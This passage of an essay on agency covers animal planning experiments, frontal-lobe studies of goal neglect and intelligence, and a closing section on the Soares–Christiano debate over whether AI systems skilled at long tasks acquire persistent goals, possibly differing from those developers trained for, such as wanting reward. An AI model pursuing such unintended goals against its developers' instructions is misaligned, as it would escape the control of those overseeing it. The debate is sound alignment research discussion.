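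On a staged account, no animal should have a later trait without the earlier ones, whereas a simple list of traits allows any combination consistent with their definitions. An animal might then plan without being able to reflect on its plans, but there can be no double dissociation between an earlier stage and a later one.

Part of this prediction is true by definition, because a tier that supervises planning can't exist in an animal that doesn't plan, just as Ngo's flexibility can't exist in a system with no plans to revise. The part about groups of skills is worth testing. Tomasello's rational stage includes making tools, inferring causes, understanding what others are trying to do and reflecting on one's own decisions. If this is a real stage, those skills should mostly occur together, and only in animals with the skills of the stage below.

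Tomasello also applies his stages to children, and his timetable counts against the prediction. If someone hides a toy under the only cloth on a table, an eight-month-old retrieves it. With two cloths, an infant who has found the toy under cloth A will often look there again, even after watching someone put it under cloth B. Children usually stop making this mistake by about 11 months. In Tomasello's account, one cloth requires only a decision to act or not, whereas two require the child to compare actions and suppress one.

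He dates intentional agency in children to 9–12 months and metacognitive agency to the age of three or four. But he also dates *joint* agency, in which two people coordinate their attention and actions, to 9–12 months. In his account of evolution, joint agency comes after metacognition in apes, perhaps in *Homo heidelbergensis*. Children therefore develop part of the last stage about two years before metacognitive agency, which is supposed to precede it.

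Tomasello could correctly reply that development needn't repeat evolution. But if children can act jointly before they have metacognitive control, then the evolutionary order, even if it is correct, isn't the only possible one.

### Storing food and saving tools

Planning for a future need is a useful test case because many psychologists have thought only humans could do it. Tomasello told Carroll that apes do "a little bit" of future planning, far less than people do. The three best-known experiments involve jays, apes and ravens.

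Raby and colleagues, including Anthony Dickinson, who helped develop the devaluation test, published *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* in 2007. These birds store food and return for it later. For six days, each jay woke on alternate mornings in a room where it got breakfast and a room where it didn't. During this time, the researchers served pine nuts only as powder, which jays can't store. Then one evening they unexpectedly provided whole nuts and storage trays in both rooms. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the room with no breakfast.

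In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but always peanuts in one and dog food in the other. They tended to store each food in the room that didn't usually have it. They hadn't gone hungry in either room, so they weren't just storing food where they had been hungry. Storing food in these rooms had never earned them a reward, either. Sceptics can still suggest that jays have an inborn tendency to spread each kind of food around.

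Another experiment, by Correia, Dickinson and Clayton, makes that explanation less attractive. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food normally prefers to store a different one. But when jays had learned that they would want the first food again by the time they returned, they stored more of it, although they didn't want it at the time. This is a kind of devaluation test based on the food's future value.

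In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones before sending it to a waiting room for an hour. When the ape returned, it could get the reward only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, but they also failed frequently. One orangutan and one bonobo succeeded after an overnight delay of 14 hours.

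In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath gave five ravens a similar problem. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to swap a token for food. Later, with no box in sight, they had to choose the stone over useless objects, 15 minutes before they could use it. They usually chose correctly, even with a 17-hour delay, and they did well with the token too. They also often gave up a small treat to take the useful object.

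Ravens store food in the wild, but they don't regularly use tools there, and they don't barter. Their success is therefore harder to attribute to a specialised instinct than the jays' success.

### The objection from associative learning

In the tool experiments, however, the animals had repeatedly earned rewards during training for using the right object. This could have made the object attractive in itself, just as a rat acting from habit comes to value pressing a lever.

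If a raven's stored value for the stone grows by the same rule as the rat's for the lever, and the food in the box is worth 1, the stone is worth about 0.88 after 20 successes. The useless objects have never produced anything, so they are still worth 0. A raven that takes whatever it values most will pick the stone over both the useless objects and a treat worth 0.5. Its choices would look like foresight and self-control even if it had no idea it would see the box again.

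In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated the ape and raven experiments with a more sophisticated learning model of this kind and reproduced the main results of both. In the simulations, the correct objects had acquired high values before the first tests. The simulations also reproduced the difference between the two studies, because the model was sensitive to how often each animal had earned rewards in training and testing. Lind concludes that the claim of a special planning mechanism has little support.

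The simulations show that the animals could have succeeded without planning, but not that they did. Some researchers on the other side acknowledge that their own results are ambiguous. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object and traded it for food after a considerable delay, which an earlier study had suggested they couldn't do. It also says that the apes may have chosen the object because training had rewarded it so heavily.

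Defenders of animal planning reply that the ravens gave up the treat more readily when they could use the tool immediately than when they had to wait, so they seem to have considered when it would be useful. But the value a bird has learned to place on a tool can also shrink with delay. Defenders can also cite a control in which Mulcahy and Call rewarded apes just for bringing the tool back, with no apparatus to use it on. The apes brought it back less often. This is evidence against a simple association between carrying the tool and being fed, but it doesn't rule out that the tool gained value through use.

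Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, have a better reply, because more than one tool in their experiment had been useful before. A crow saw an apparatus containing food, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored one that had worked elsewhere. A fixed value for each tool can't explain this, but a crow could still have learned to pick a particular tool after seeing a particular apparatus, since the apparatus it was about to use was also the one it had just seen. Boeckle and colleagues say there is no consensus about whether animals plan for specific future events.

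More generally, *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that associative learning can't explain everything birds do, partly because chicks solve some problems they have never encountered before. The rats that pass devaluation tests are also evidence that associative learning can't explain all behavior. So animals have ways of choosing besides associative learning, but it is uncertain whether the apes and ravens used them in these experiments. The jay experiments are less vulnerable to Lind's objection, although they concern only food storing.

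### Planning in spiders

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, provide some of the best evidence that an animal can choose a route before setting out. Their ancestors separated from those of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), Cross and Jackson tested 15 species of spider, including *Portia* and its relatives. They placed each spider on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one with prey inside. The boxes were too far to reach by jumping, and water surrounded the platform under the tower, so the spider had to climb down and take one of two roundabout walkways. From the bottom it couldn't see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

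A spider that simply headed for its prey, or took the first walkway it came to, would not have done this. But the process might be fairly simple. Earlier experiments by Tarsitano and Andrew suggest that *Portia* runs its gaze along a possible route and turns back when it meets a gap. The spider might then need to remember only where the unbroken route starts, without imagining walking the whole route. Its choice still depends on where the route leads, and it chooses before taking a step, so this is a modest form of both consequentialism and planning.

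The spiders fit the rule that later traits require earlier ones, because they also pursue prey in the simple way that lizards do. They show that planning a route doesn't depend on anything specific to mammals. Nobody knows whether *Portia* has the other abilities that Tomasello assigns to an executive tier, such as suppressing one imagined action in favour of another. Tomasello restricts his account to the line leading to humans, and he told Carroll that he doesn't know about insects and octopuses.

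### Living animals as stand-ins for ancestors

Tomasello uses squirrels and chimpanzees to represent the first mammals and the first apes, which nobody can test. But squirrels, chimpanzees and lizards are not our ancestors. Lizards have kept evolving since their line separated from ours. If they can't compare two actions, early land vertebrates may have lacked the ability too, or they may have had it and lizards later lost it.

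*Вверх по ступеням агентности* ("Up the Staircase of Agency"), Kozintsev's (2024) review of Tomasello's book, defends the method up to a point. Kozintsev acknowledges that evolution is more like a tree than a ladder, but argues that if branches leave the trunk one after another and then change little, the survivors can give a fair idea of what the trunk was like at each stage. Chimpanzees seem to be a good example. They have changed so much less than humans in the past six million years that the primatologist Richard Wrangham put the common ancestor of both in the chimpanzee genus.

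*Evolutionary foundations of social identity* makes a more direct argument for using apes. If all living species of great ape share an ability, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, since each is unlikely to have evolved it separately in a short time. The same reasoning could support the mammal stage, but only with evidence from many kinds of mammal, not just squirrels.

Kozintsev is more worried by what Tomasello leaves out. The book barely covers the minds of fish, amphibians or monkeys, and the sharp breaks between stages may exist only because the chosen animals are so far apart. Kozintsev thinks only the last leap, to language, is beyond doubt. Tomasello describes the transitions as gradual, but *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) still calls the resulting architectures "qualitatively distinct". Both descriptions could be true, but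 finding out would require studying the animals in between.

*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that there are levels of agency but says there is no reason to start with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also have quite sophisticated behaviour. Tomasello does think the first vertebrates had goals. He told Carroll that there isn't much research on fish. That is a sensible reason to begin a book with lizards, but it isn't evidence about where agency began.

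### A ladder or a patchwork?

The alternative to a ladder is a patchwork, in which each species has whatever skills its way of life favoured, in no fixed order. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* takes this view and argues that cognitive skills are not necessarily linked. Several kinds of bird do about as well as non-human primates on tests of causal reasoning and delayed gratification. If closeness to humans determined an animal's abilities, apes should do well on most tests and birds badly. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) compared ravens with apes on a broad set of tests and found similar results on many of them.

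Ravens alone are not much of a problem for the ladder. Tomasello accepts, in a passage quoted under emptywheel's post, that crows and parrots have almost certainly evolved executive control separately. If two lineages went through the same stages in the same order, that would support the ladder, because it would suggest that the order is hard to avoid. But the birds do show that an animal's stage can't be inferred from its place in the family tree.

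Animals that have one skill from a stage but seem to lack the rest, such as dogs, are harder to place on the ladder. When a human points to hidden food, chimpanzees usually fail to find it, although they succeed in a very similar control test. Tomasello attributes this to their lack of the common ground that humans share, which belongs to his last stage. Yet he and his colleagues found in 2002 that dogs are good at following human pointing, and nobody credits dogs with everything that chimpanzees can do. Dogs may treat pointing as an order rather than as helpful information. If so, they have acquired a useful part of human communication without the understanding that supports it in people, as one would expect if agency were a patchwork of separate traits.

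Chicks raise a similar difficulty at a lower stage. Infants under about 11 months reach straight for a toy behind glass and hit the barrier, which Tomasello takes as a sign that they lack executive control. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, inexperienced chicks can get round a barrier even when this means moving away from what they want. The tests are not identical, and chicks may have an inborn rule for getting round obstacles. If they do, passing a detour test doesn't show that an animal has reached the second stage.

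The evidence best fits a mixture of ordered stages and separate traits. Some traits require others. An animal must have some way of pursuing goals before it can compare plans for reaching them, and it must have plans before it can reflect on them. No animal discussed here breaks that order, though this is largely because of how the traits are defined. The evidence is weaker for the larger groups of skills that Tomasello assigns to each stage. Some form of planning seems to have evolved in at least mammals, birds and spiders, but it may be limited to storing food in one species and choosing routes in another. If an unfamiliar animal plans its route to prey, we can infer that it has goals, but not that it also saves tools, cares about next winter or notices its own mistakes.

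## Planning, goal maintenance and intelligence after brain damage

Comparing species shows which abilities tend to occur together. Brain damage can provide a more direct test of whether they are separate, because someone who loses one ability may keep another that seemed to go with it.

Planning is worth comparing with fluid intelligence and goal maintenance. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems. Psychologists usually measure it with puzzles about shapes and patterns, such as Cattell's Culture Fair test or Raven's matrices. Goal maintenance means keeping an adopted goal in control of behaviour over time, which a person must do to be coherent over time. Some patients with brain damage are good at puzzles but not at making a plan and sticking to it.

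### Passing the tests and failing the errands

In 1991, Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice, who had also studied KF, described three patients with frontal lobe damage who generally did well on the standard tests for it. These included:

- Card sorting: the patient works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work it out again when the rule changes.
- Verbal fluency: the patient says as many words as possible that begin with a given letter, usually in one minute.
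- Trail making: the patient joins numbers and letters in alternating order, from 1 to A to 2 to B and so on.

*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes the two tasks that exposed the problems of all three patients, who did very badly on them. In the six-element task, patients had 15 minutes to divide between six jobs. They could switch whenever they liked, but had to follow several rules about the order of the jobs and the time for each. In the multiple-errands task, they had a list of things to do in a street of shops, and had to organise the trip themselves within a set of rules.

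A plausible reason for the difference is that the standard tests provide so much structure. In card sorting, the examiner responds to every card, which helps keep the patient on task. Nobody tells a patient running errands in the street to stop one and start the next. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, note that some other patients with frontal lobe problems do remarkably well on many tests despite obvious difficulties with thinking and behaviour. Neuropsychologists call this the "frontal lobe mystery".

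Failing the six-element task doesn't show whether a patient has trouble with planning or with goal maintenance. A patient might never work out how to divide up the 15 minutes, or might make a sensible schedule but become absorbed in the first job and forget to switch. Manly and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Patients did better on a similar task when they heard an occasional sound meant to break their concentration and remind them of the overall goal. The sound didn't tell them how to divide the time, so the patients it helped presumably still knew what they were supposed to do.

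In the Hotel task, people try out several office jobs for an imaginary hotel. Smith and colleagues used a version with three sorting jobs and nine minutes, too little time to finish any of them. People were told to do some of each job and to spend as long as possible on each, so the ideal was three minutes per job. The score is the number of seconds by which the time spent on each job differs from that ideal, added up across the three jobs. Someone who spent all nine minutes on one job would score 720, and someone who divided the time equally between two jobs and never started the third would score 360. Patients with damage in various parts of the brain averaged 335, and healthy people averaged 158.

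### Goal neglect and the multiple-demand network

The psychologist John Duncan calls it "goal neglect" when people understand and remember a rule but don't follow it. Goal neglect is characteristic of patients with major frontal lobe damage, but it also occurs in healthy people.

In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults five rules for responding to displays of animals and another five for displays of coloured shapes. Before each task, the researchers questioned participants until they could say how they would respond under every rule. The displays then appeared one after another, for two seconds each. If a participant responded correctly on fewer than 25% of the trials that tested a rule, the researchers counted the rule as neglected. This happened with 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases the participant could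 still give the rule correctly afterwards.

People with higher fluid intelligence followed the rules better. Fluid intelligence had a correlation of .57 with rule-following, compared with .35 to .45 with four traditional tests of short-term memory, such as repeating a list of digits. The correlation stayed at .57 when the researchers left out rules that participants could no longer describe, so forgetting can't explain it. Slowness might explain some of it, though, because someone who tried to apply a rule but couldn't do so within about two seconds would get the same score as someone who ignored it.

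Earlier experiments by Duncan's group suggest that people have difficulty setting up the task rather than carrying it out. They neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know the extra rules won't apply in the upcoming trials. Duncan thinks people have to turn instructions into a mental program that separates the parts of the task and specifies when each rule applies. If the program is too complex for them to build properly, some parts never control what they do. Intelligence tests are difficult for the same reason, because each new puzzle requires a new program.

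Duncan links this ability to a "multiple-demand" network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that are active during many different tasks. In monkeys, neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex change what they respond to according to the current task, so this region could support many kinds of tasks. On this theory, fluid intelligence and much of what neuropsychologists call frontal control depend on the same network. If so, people who lose the ability to keep new, complicated goals in control of their behavior should also do worse on intelligence tests.

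A simple version of this theory doesn't easily explain Shallice and Burgess's patients, who failed at managing several goals but did well on the standard tests. Duncan and his colleagues have therefore tried to find out which frontal deficits fluid intelligence explains.

### Correcting for intelligence

They estimate how much worse patients would do on a task just because they have lower fluid intelligence, then check whether the actual deficit is larger. In the Hotel task data from Smith and colleagues, for example, patients had an average IQ of 96 on the Culture Fair test and healthy people had an average of 107. Within each group, people with higher IQs did somewhat better on the Hotel task. The reported correlation implies an improvement of nearly 4 seconds per IQ point, so the 11-point gap accounts for about 42 seconds. The patients were 177 seconds worse, which leaves about 135 seconds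 that the IQ gap doesn't explain.

In 2010, María Roca, Duncan and colleagues applied this correction to patients with frontal lobe damage. After adjusting for fluid intelligence, they no longer found a significant deficit in card sorting or verbal fluency, but the patients still had deficits in multitasking, as measured by the Hotel task, and on tests of social understanding. Roca and colleagues tentatively linked these remaining deficits to damage at the very front of the frontal lobes.

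The same researchers have found a similar division in other conditions. In their schizophrenia study, 15 patients did worse than 14 healthy people on every test. After correcting for fluid intelligence, the differences in card sorting, fluency and trail making were no longer significant, but the difference in the Hotel task still was. Within the two groups, fluid intelligence had correlations of .44 to .68 with the three standard tests and only .05 with the Hotel task.

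In *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013) studied a disease that gradually damages the frontal lobes. Early-stage patients had a significant deficit in the Hotel task but not in the three standard tests, which resembles the frontal lobe mystery. More advanced patients had deficits in all four. After the correction for intelligence, the early patients' Hotel deficit was no longer significant, and only the advanced patients still differed from healthy people. The early group contained just 16 patients, so the study can't establish whether their problem with multitasking went beyond a loss of intelligence.

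Roca and colleagues say that intelligence "entirely" explains the deficits in the standard tests, but their sample was small, so a deficit may still exist even if it is no longer significant after adjusting for intelligence.

Whether fluid intelligence explains a deficit can also depend on where the damage is. In the Iowa gambling task, people choose cards from four decks, two of which offer bigger wins but lose money in the long run. Fluid intelligence explained why Roca's original frontal patients did poorly on this task, but not why the patients with dementia did. Roca and colleagues suggest that this is because few of the original patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Reber's patients.

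### The dispute about fluency

Shallice and the neuropsychologist Lisa Cipolotti have a similar explanation for their disagreement with Roca about verbal fluency. They point out that Roca's original study included only seven patients with damage to the left lateral frontal area, and only two with damage to the part that seems to matter most for fluency. In *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues (2020) tested 53 patients with damage to either the left or the right frontal lobe. Healthy people averaged 12.2 on verbal fluency, patients with right frontal damage 11.8, and patients with left frontal damage only 7.6. Lower intelligence couldn't explain this, because the patients did not differ significantly from healthy people on tests of fluid intelligence.

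Chan, MacPherson and colleagues, including Shallice and Cipolotti, found the same for fluency and for the Stroop test in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018). In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a printed word that means a different colour. Frontal patients averaged 154 seconds for 112 words, compared with 125 seconds for healthy people. The difference remained after correction for fluid intelligence, although only 23 patients took this test.

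The table shows whether patients still had a significant deficit after the correction. A dash means that the researchers did not report this test.

| Patients | Card sorting | Verbal fluency | Hotel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal damage (Roca, 2010) | no | no | yes |
| Frontotemporal dementia | no | no | only if advanced |
| Schizophrenia | no | no | yes |
| Frontal damage (Chan, 2018) | – | yes | – |
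| Frontal damage (Cipolotti, 2020) | – | yes | – |
| Damage in various areas (Smith, 2022) | – | – | yes |

The two groups of researchers therefore disagree about fluency, but nothing in the table contradicts the claim that multitasking involves more than fluid intelligence.

Cipolotti and colleagues also counted how often patients broke the rules of the fluency test, for instance by saying "Samantha" for the letter S when names were not allowed. Left frontal patients did this 2.3 times on average, right frontal patients 1.0 times and healthy people 0.7 times. Among the patients, rule-breaking had no significant correlation with fluid intelligence, even though breaking a rule that one understands sounds a lot like goal neglect. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that a general failure to control behaviour by goals should also have lowered scores on the demanding intelligence tests. They suspect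 a more specific problem with monitoring one's own responses.

Duncan could reply that neglect in his experiments increases with the complexity of the instructions, and the rules of a fluency test are very simple, so his theory might predict only a weak relation to intelligence here. A fairer test would be to give the same patients one task with two rules and another with ten, and see whether intelligence matters more for the second.

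### The dispute about the network

In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) challenged the anatomical half of Duncan's theory. They gave Raven's matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only frontal damage lowered scores significantly, and damage on the right lowered them more than damage on the left. The 153 patients whose damage reached the multiple-demand network did not score significantly lower than the 23 whose damage missed it. How much of a patient's damage lay within the network did not matter either.

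Smith and colleagues found the opposite in their much smaller sample. Patients who had lost more of the network tended to have lower IQs, with a correlation of −.53. The correlation was still −.39 when they left out nine patients who had taken part in an earlier study that had found the same result.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured damage. Smith and colleagues used the volume of damage within the network, while Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each patient's damage that fell within it. A patient with 2 ml of damage, all inside the network, would score 100% on the percentage measure. A patient with 40 ml, half of it inside, would score only 50%, despite having lost ten times as much of the network. A percentage could easily miss an effect that depends on volume. The two studies also used different intelligence tests. Cipolotti and colleagues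 say that their results don't rule out Duncan's view.

Even if fluid intelligence depended mainly on the right frontal lobe rather than on a wider network, it could still share a mechanism with goal maintenance. The location of brain damage helps separate the two traits only if it shows that different damage impairs each of them.

### Is goal maintenance a single ability?

If intelligence doesn't explain trouble with multitasking, the obvious alternative is a separate ability to keep track of goals. Smith and colleagues tested this idea on 32 patients and 30 healthy people, using three tasks. These included the Hotel task and Situations, a set of 12 short stories about everyday life with questions about the best thing to do and about people's behaviour and feelings.

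The third task, Switch Time, was designed to isolate what might go wrong in the Hotel task. Participants repeatedly answered a question about either a picture or a word, and had to switch between the two when a cue changed shape slightly. The cue changed after 4, 6 or 12 trials of the same kind. If patients become too absorbed in what they are doing, they should find it especially hard to switch after a long run.

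| Measure | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel: seconds from the ideal | 335 | 158 |
| Situations: errors | 17% | 12% |
| Situations: time to answer correctly | 10.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Switch Time: extra errors after 12 trials instead of 4 | 8 points | 2 points |
| Switch Time: extra time after 12 trials instead of 4 | 0.66 s | 0.00 s |

Patients did significantly worse on every measure except the extra errors in Switch Time, and correcting for fluid intelligence removed none of these differences. A long run therefore made it harder for patients to switch, but this difficulty had a correlation of only −.01 with their performance on the Hotel task. If absorption in one job were the main reason for failing the Hotel task, the patients who found it hardest to switch after a long run should have done worst on it.

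The patients' scores on the different tasks were mostly unrelated. The only significant correlation across tasks was .43, between answering slowly in Situations and switching slowly after a long run. Damage to the multiple-demand network didn't predict performance on any task. Neither did damage to the default mode network, another set of brain regions, which Smith and colleagues had thought might keep track of the wider context of an activity. The six patients whose performance fell furthest below what their intelligence predicted had damage in very different parts of the brain.

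Smith and colleagues conclude that these tasks probably don't measure any single ability. Running a pretend hotel requires reading, sorting, watching the time, remembering the instructions and deciding when to move on. Damage to any of these abilities could cause a failure, and a problem with one could interfere with the others. A failure therefore doesn't show that people have a separate ability for such tasks.

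This is a good reason not to infer a faculty of goal maintenance from failures at multitasking, but the low correlations are weak evidence. With 32 patients, a correlation has to exceed about .35 to be significant, and the Hotel score correlated at .31 with speed in Situations. The true figure could plausibly be anything from about zero to .6. Single tests also contain a lot of chance variation, which lowers the correlations between them. If two abilities correlate at .6 but half the variation in each test score is noise, the scores will correlate at about .3, and a study of this size will usually not find a significant correlation.

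The results count against one ability that dominates performance on all three tasks, but they leave room for one that contributes modestly to each.

### Loss of drive

Someone could also understand a goal and have a good plan for reaching it, but never start. Neurologists use "apathy" to mean a loss of the motivation to begin activities and keep them up. Intelligence tests are not well suited to detecting apathy, because the examiner supplies the goal and tells the patient when to begin.

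Fluency tests come a little closer, because the patient has to keep producing answers without further prompting. Cipolotti and colleagues discuss a process called "energization", the effort needed to start mental operations that neither the surroundings nor long practice triggers. Some researchers locate it in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes. An earlier study from Cipolotti's department found that patients with damage there did worse on eight fluency tasks, verbal and non-verbal. In the 2020 study, patients with damage towards the middle of the frontal lobes scored 8.9 for verbal fluency, compared with 12.3 for healthy people, and the difference remained after correcting for fluid intelligence.

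Other results from the same study fit this explanation less well. In a drawing test, participants made as many different designs as they could by joining dots with four straight lines. Left frontal patients attempted 28 designs on average and right frontal patients 26, compared with 29 for healthy people. This small difference is weak evidence of a general lack of drive. The patients made about three times as many errors as healthy people, so their main problem was getting designs right rather than producing them. The averages for attempts include patients whose damage was elsewhere in the frontal lobes, so they could hide a loss of drive in a few people.

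Fluency is also a poor measure of everyday drive. Finding fewer words in a minute and sitting at home all day with nothing one wants to do are different problems, and a patient could have either without the other.

### Executive functions in healthy people

Psychologists have also looked for separate abilities in people without brain damage. The best-known study, by Akira Miyake and colleagues in 2000, concerned "executive functions", the processes that control other mental processes. Anderson (2017), in *Binet’s Error*, summarises its results. Miyake and colleagues distinguished three functions:

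- Inhibition: suppressing a strong or distracting response.
- Shifting: switching between tasks or ways of thinking.
- Updating: revising the contents of working memory, the information one is currently keeping in mind.

They used several tests for each function and estimated what those tests had in common, which reduces the noise that affects comparisons between single tests. The three functions correlated with one another at .42 to .63, but a model with three separate functions fitted the scores best.

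If two functions correlate at .63, one accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other; at .42, it's about 18%. Someone who is good at shifting is therefore likely to be good at updating, but there will be many exceptions. The functions are distinct but not independent, roughly as height and weight are.

Friedman and colleagues later found that only one of the three functions, updating, predicted intelligence. This would suggest that an intelligent person may be no better than average at switching between tasks. However, Anderson notes that many other studies have found that inhibition and shifting are also related to intelligence.

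None of the three functions exactly matches a trait on Ngo's list. Shifting resembles flexibility, but a person can switch quickly between two tasks on a computer without being able to think of a new plan when the old one fails. Inhibition helps with coherence by stopping impulses from interfering with a goal, but someone could be very good at inhibiting impulses and still forget the goal.

### Which dissociations are double?

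Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on the standard frontal tests but badly on multitasking. This is a single dissociation, so multitasking might just be harder, as complex mazes were for Lashley's rats. To rule this out, researchers would need patients who do badly on intelligence tests or card sorting but manage several goals normally.

The closest candidates are people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that disrupts communication between neurons. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 patients with 42 healthy people. The patients did significantly worse on tests of fluid intelligence, card sorting, fluency and trail making. The researchers were surprised that the patients didn't also do significantly worse on the Hotel task.

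This doesn't establish a reverse case, because the patients may have had a multitasking deficit that the study was too small to detect. On average, they were 66 seconds further from the ideal than healthy people. Given how much the scores varied, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 24 seconds better to 155 seconds worse. The result suggests a smaller problem than in the schizophrenia study, where patients were 230 seconds worse on the same version of the task.

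Fluency and fluid intelligence provide a better case for a double dissociation. In the study of 227 patients, those with left frontal damage did worse on fluency than those with right frontal damage, but better on Raven's matrices. A single capacity can't produce this reversal, so something besides fluid intelligence must affect fluency, at least in these patients.

A low fluency score may have little to do with goals. Fluency requires finding words, and the left side of the brain usually handles most language. Cipolotti and colleagues excluded people with obvious language problems, but a subtler difficulty in choosing between competing words could still lower the score. This double dissociation therefore separates fluid intelligence from producing words on demand, but is only weak evidence that intelligence is separate from planning or goal maintenance.

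Goal neglect is another kind of single dissociation, between knowing a rule and acting on it. Reber's patients had a similar gap between wanting a food less and choosing it less. The reverse of goal neglect would be reliably following a new rule without being able to state it. Finding people who did this would show that stating a rule and following it are partly separate abilities. But goal neglect alone shows that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee following it, even in healthy adults who could state every rule a few minutes earlier.

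## Whether the traits arrive together in trained AI systems

Unlike brain damage, which removes abilities a person already had, training adds abilities, so the question for AI systems is whether training that produces one trait tends to produce the others too. If it does, a developer who wanted only a system that finishes long jobs might end up with one that also has persistent goals of its own.

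### Soares's argument

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued for a connection of this kind in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want very much, and asking when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares thought that the models' lack of wants was more or less the same fact as their weakness at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects. With one step filled in from an earlier comment of his, the argument goes:

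1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can write a complete plan in advance that deals with all of them.
3. A system that succeeds must therefore keep finding its way back towards one target, whatever gets in the way.
4. A system that does this wants the target "in the behaviorist sense".

The last step makes no claim about feelings or what happens inside the system. Soares borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky: nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

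Complete plans get too big because they have to cover every possible sequence of results. If a biologist wants to run ten experiments in a row, each with three possible results that call for different follow-ups, a complete plan would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, and she would have to work out beforehand what each possible result would mean. If she decides as she goes, she has to interpret only the ten results she gets.

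In Ngo's terms, wanting in this sense is mostly flexibility plus coherence over time. Soares calls his point almost tautological, and a system that changed goals after every setback would indeed finish few long projects. But a system could meet his definition without representing itself or caring about anything beyond its current project, so his argument doesn't link the ability to do long tasks to scale or self-awareness.

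Soares also claims, with admittedly less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. He expects it to be a messy mix of things that correlated with the intended goal during training.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument shifts between two senses of "want". Suppose someone asks a capable system which action would produce the most X, and it gives excellent advice that accounts for every obstacle. If they then ask about Y, it may give equally good advice. The system wants X in Soares's sense while it works on X, but anyone can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Christiano said that arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of want that people can't control so easily, and that skill at long tasks doesn't show that a system has one.

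He also asked Soares to name a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things. Someone answered with a test Soares had proposed in a similar discussion. Researchers would train a model only on text from before about 1990, then see whether it could invent certain indirect ways of telling a superintelligent machine what to value. This would be a good test of original thought, but a model could presumably pass it without wanting anything in particular.

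Christiano expects more capable systems to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. He attributes this to general competence rather than to long tasks, and he thinks every new language model provides some evidence about it.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares by separating the question of whether long tasks require wants from the question of whether people will be able to see and control those wants. In his view, an agent that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. Christiano said that, if so, it would be clearer to point out that language model agents already pursue goals and are getting better at it. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly what he had been telling people.

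Much of the dispute was therefore about the meaning of a word. The remaining question is whether a system still wants the same thing when its instructions change, and Soares's four steps don't answer it.

### Long projects from short-sighted parts

Another commenter imagined an AI with a six-month objective. A person reviews each hour of its work and rates how useful it looks for the objective. The AI might then care only about getting a good rating for the current hour, while the project still moves forward. This feedback is also much easier to collect. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so one project provides about 1,000 ratings but only one final result. However, people will misjudge which steps will help, and the commenter accepted that this might make the AI less competitive.

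Companies seem to work this way already, since a company can carry out a ten-year project with employees who mostly want to please their managers this month. Someone objected that this still involves plenty of wanting, because a manager's job is to make employees want the right things. The commenter who made the comparison agreed, but doubted that the employees' wants had to be long-term. If that is right, a group can have large-scale goals that few of its members share.

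Soares's point about the size of plans partly answers proposals like these. An AI adviser can't provide a complete plan at the start. Either its plan includes running a system that thinks about events as they happen, or people have to keep reporting back and asking for the next step. Soares thinks that in either case people would be relying on something that steers the project throughout, and that calling it an adviser shouldn't reassure them.

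His critics saw no important difference between asking for advice once and asking a thousand times, since each time the system might aim only to give a good answer. They seem to be right that the argument leaves this possibility open. The size of the plan shows that something has to keep thinking, but not that it has to want the final outcome.

### Changing the target

One test suggested by Christiano's reply is to give a system target X, let it get well into the work, and then replace X with Y. Blocking the system's old routine at the same time would help, for the reason shown in the table.

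| What the system does next | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| pursues Y, and works around obstacles to Y | the system wants whatever people tell it to want |
| repeats the steps that served X, even where they no longer work | a habit |
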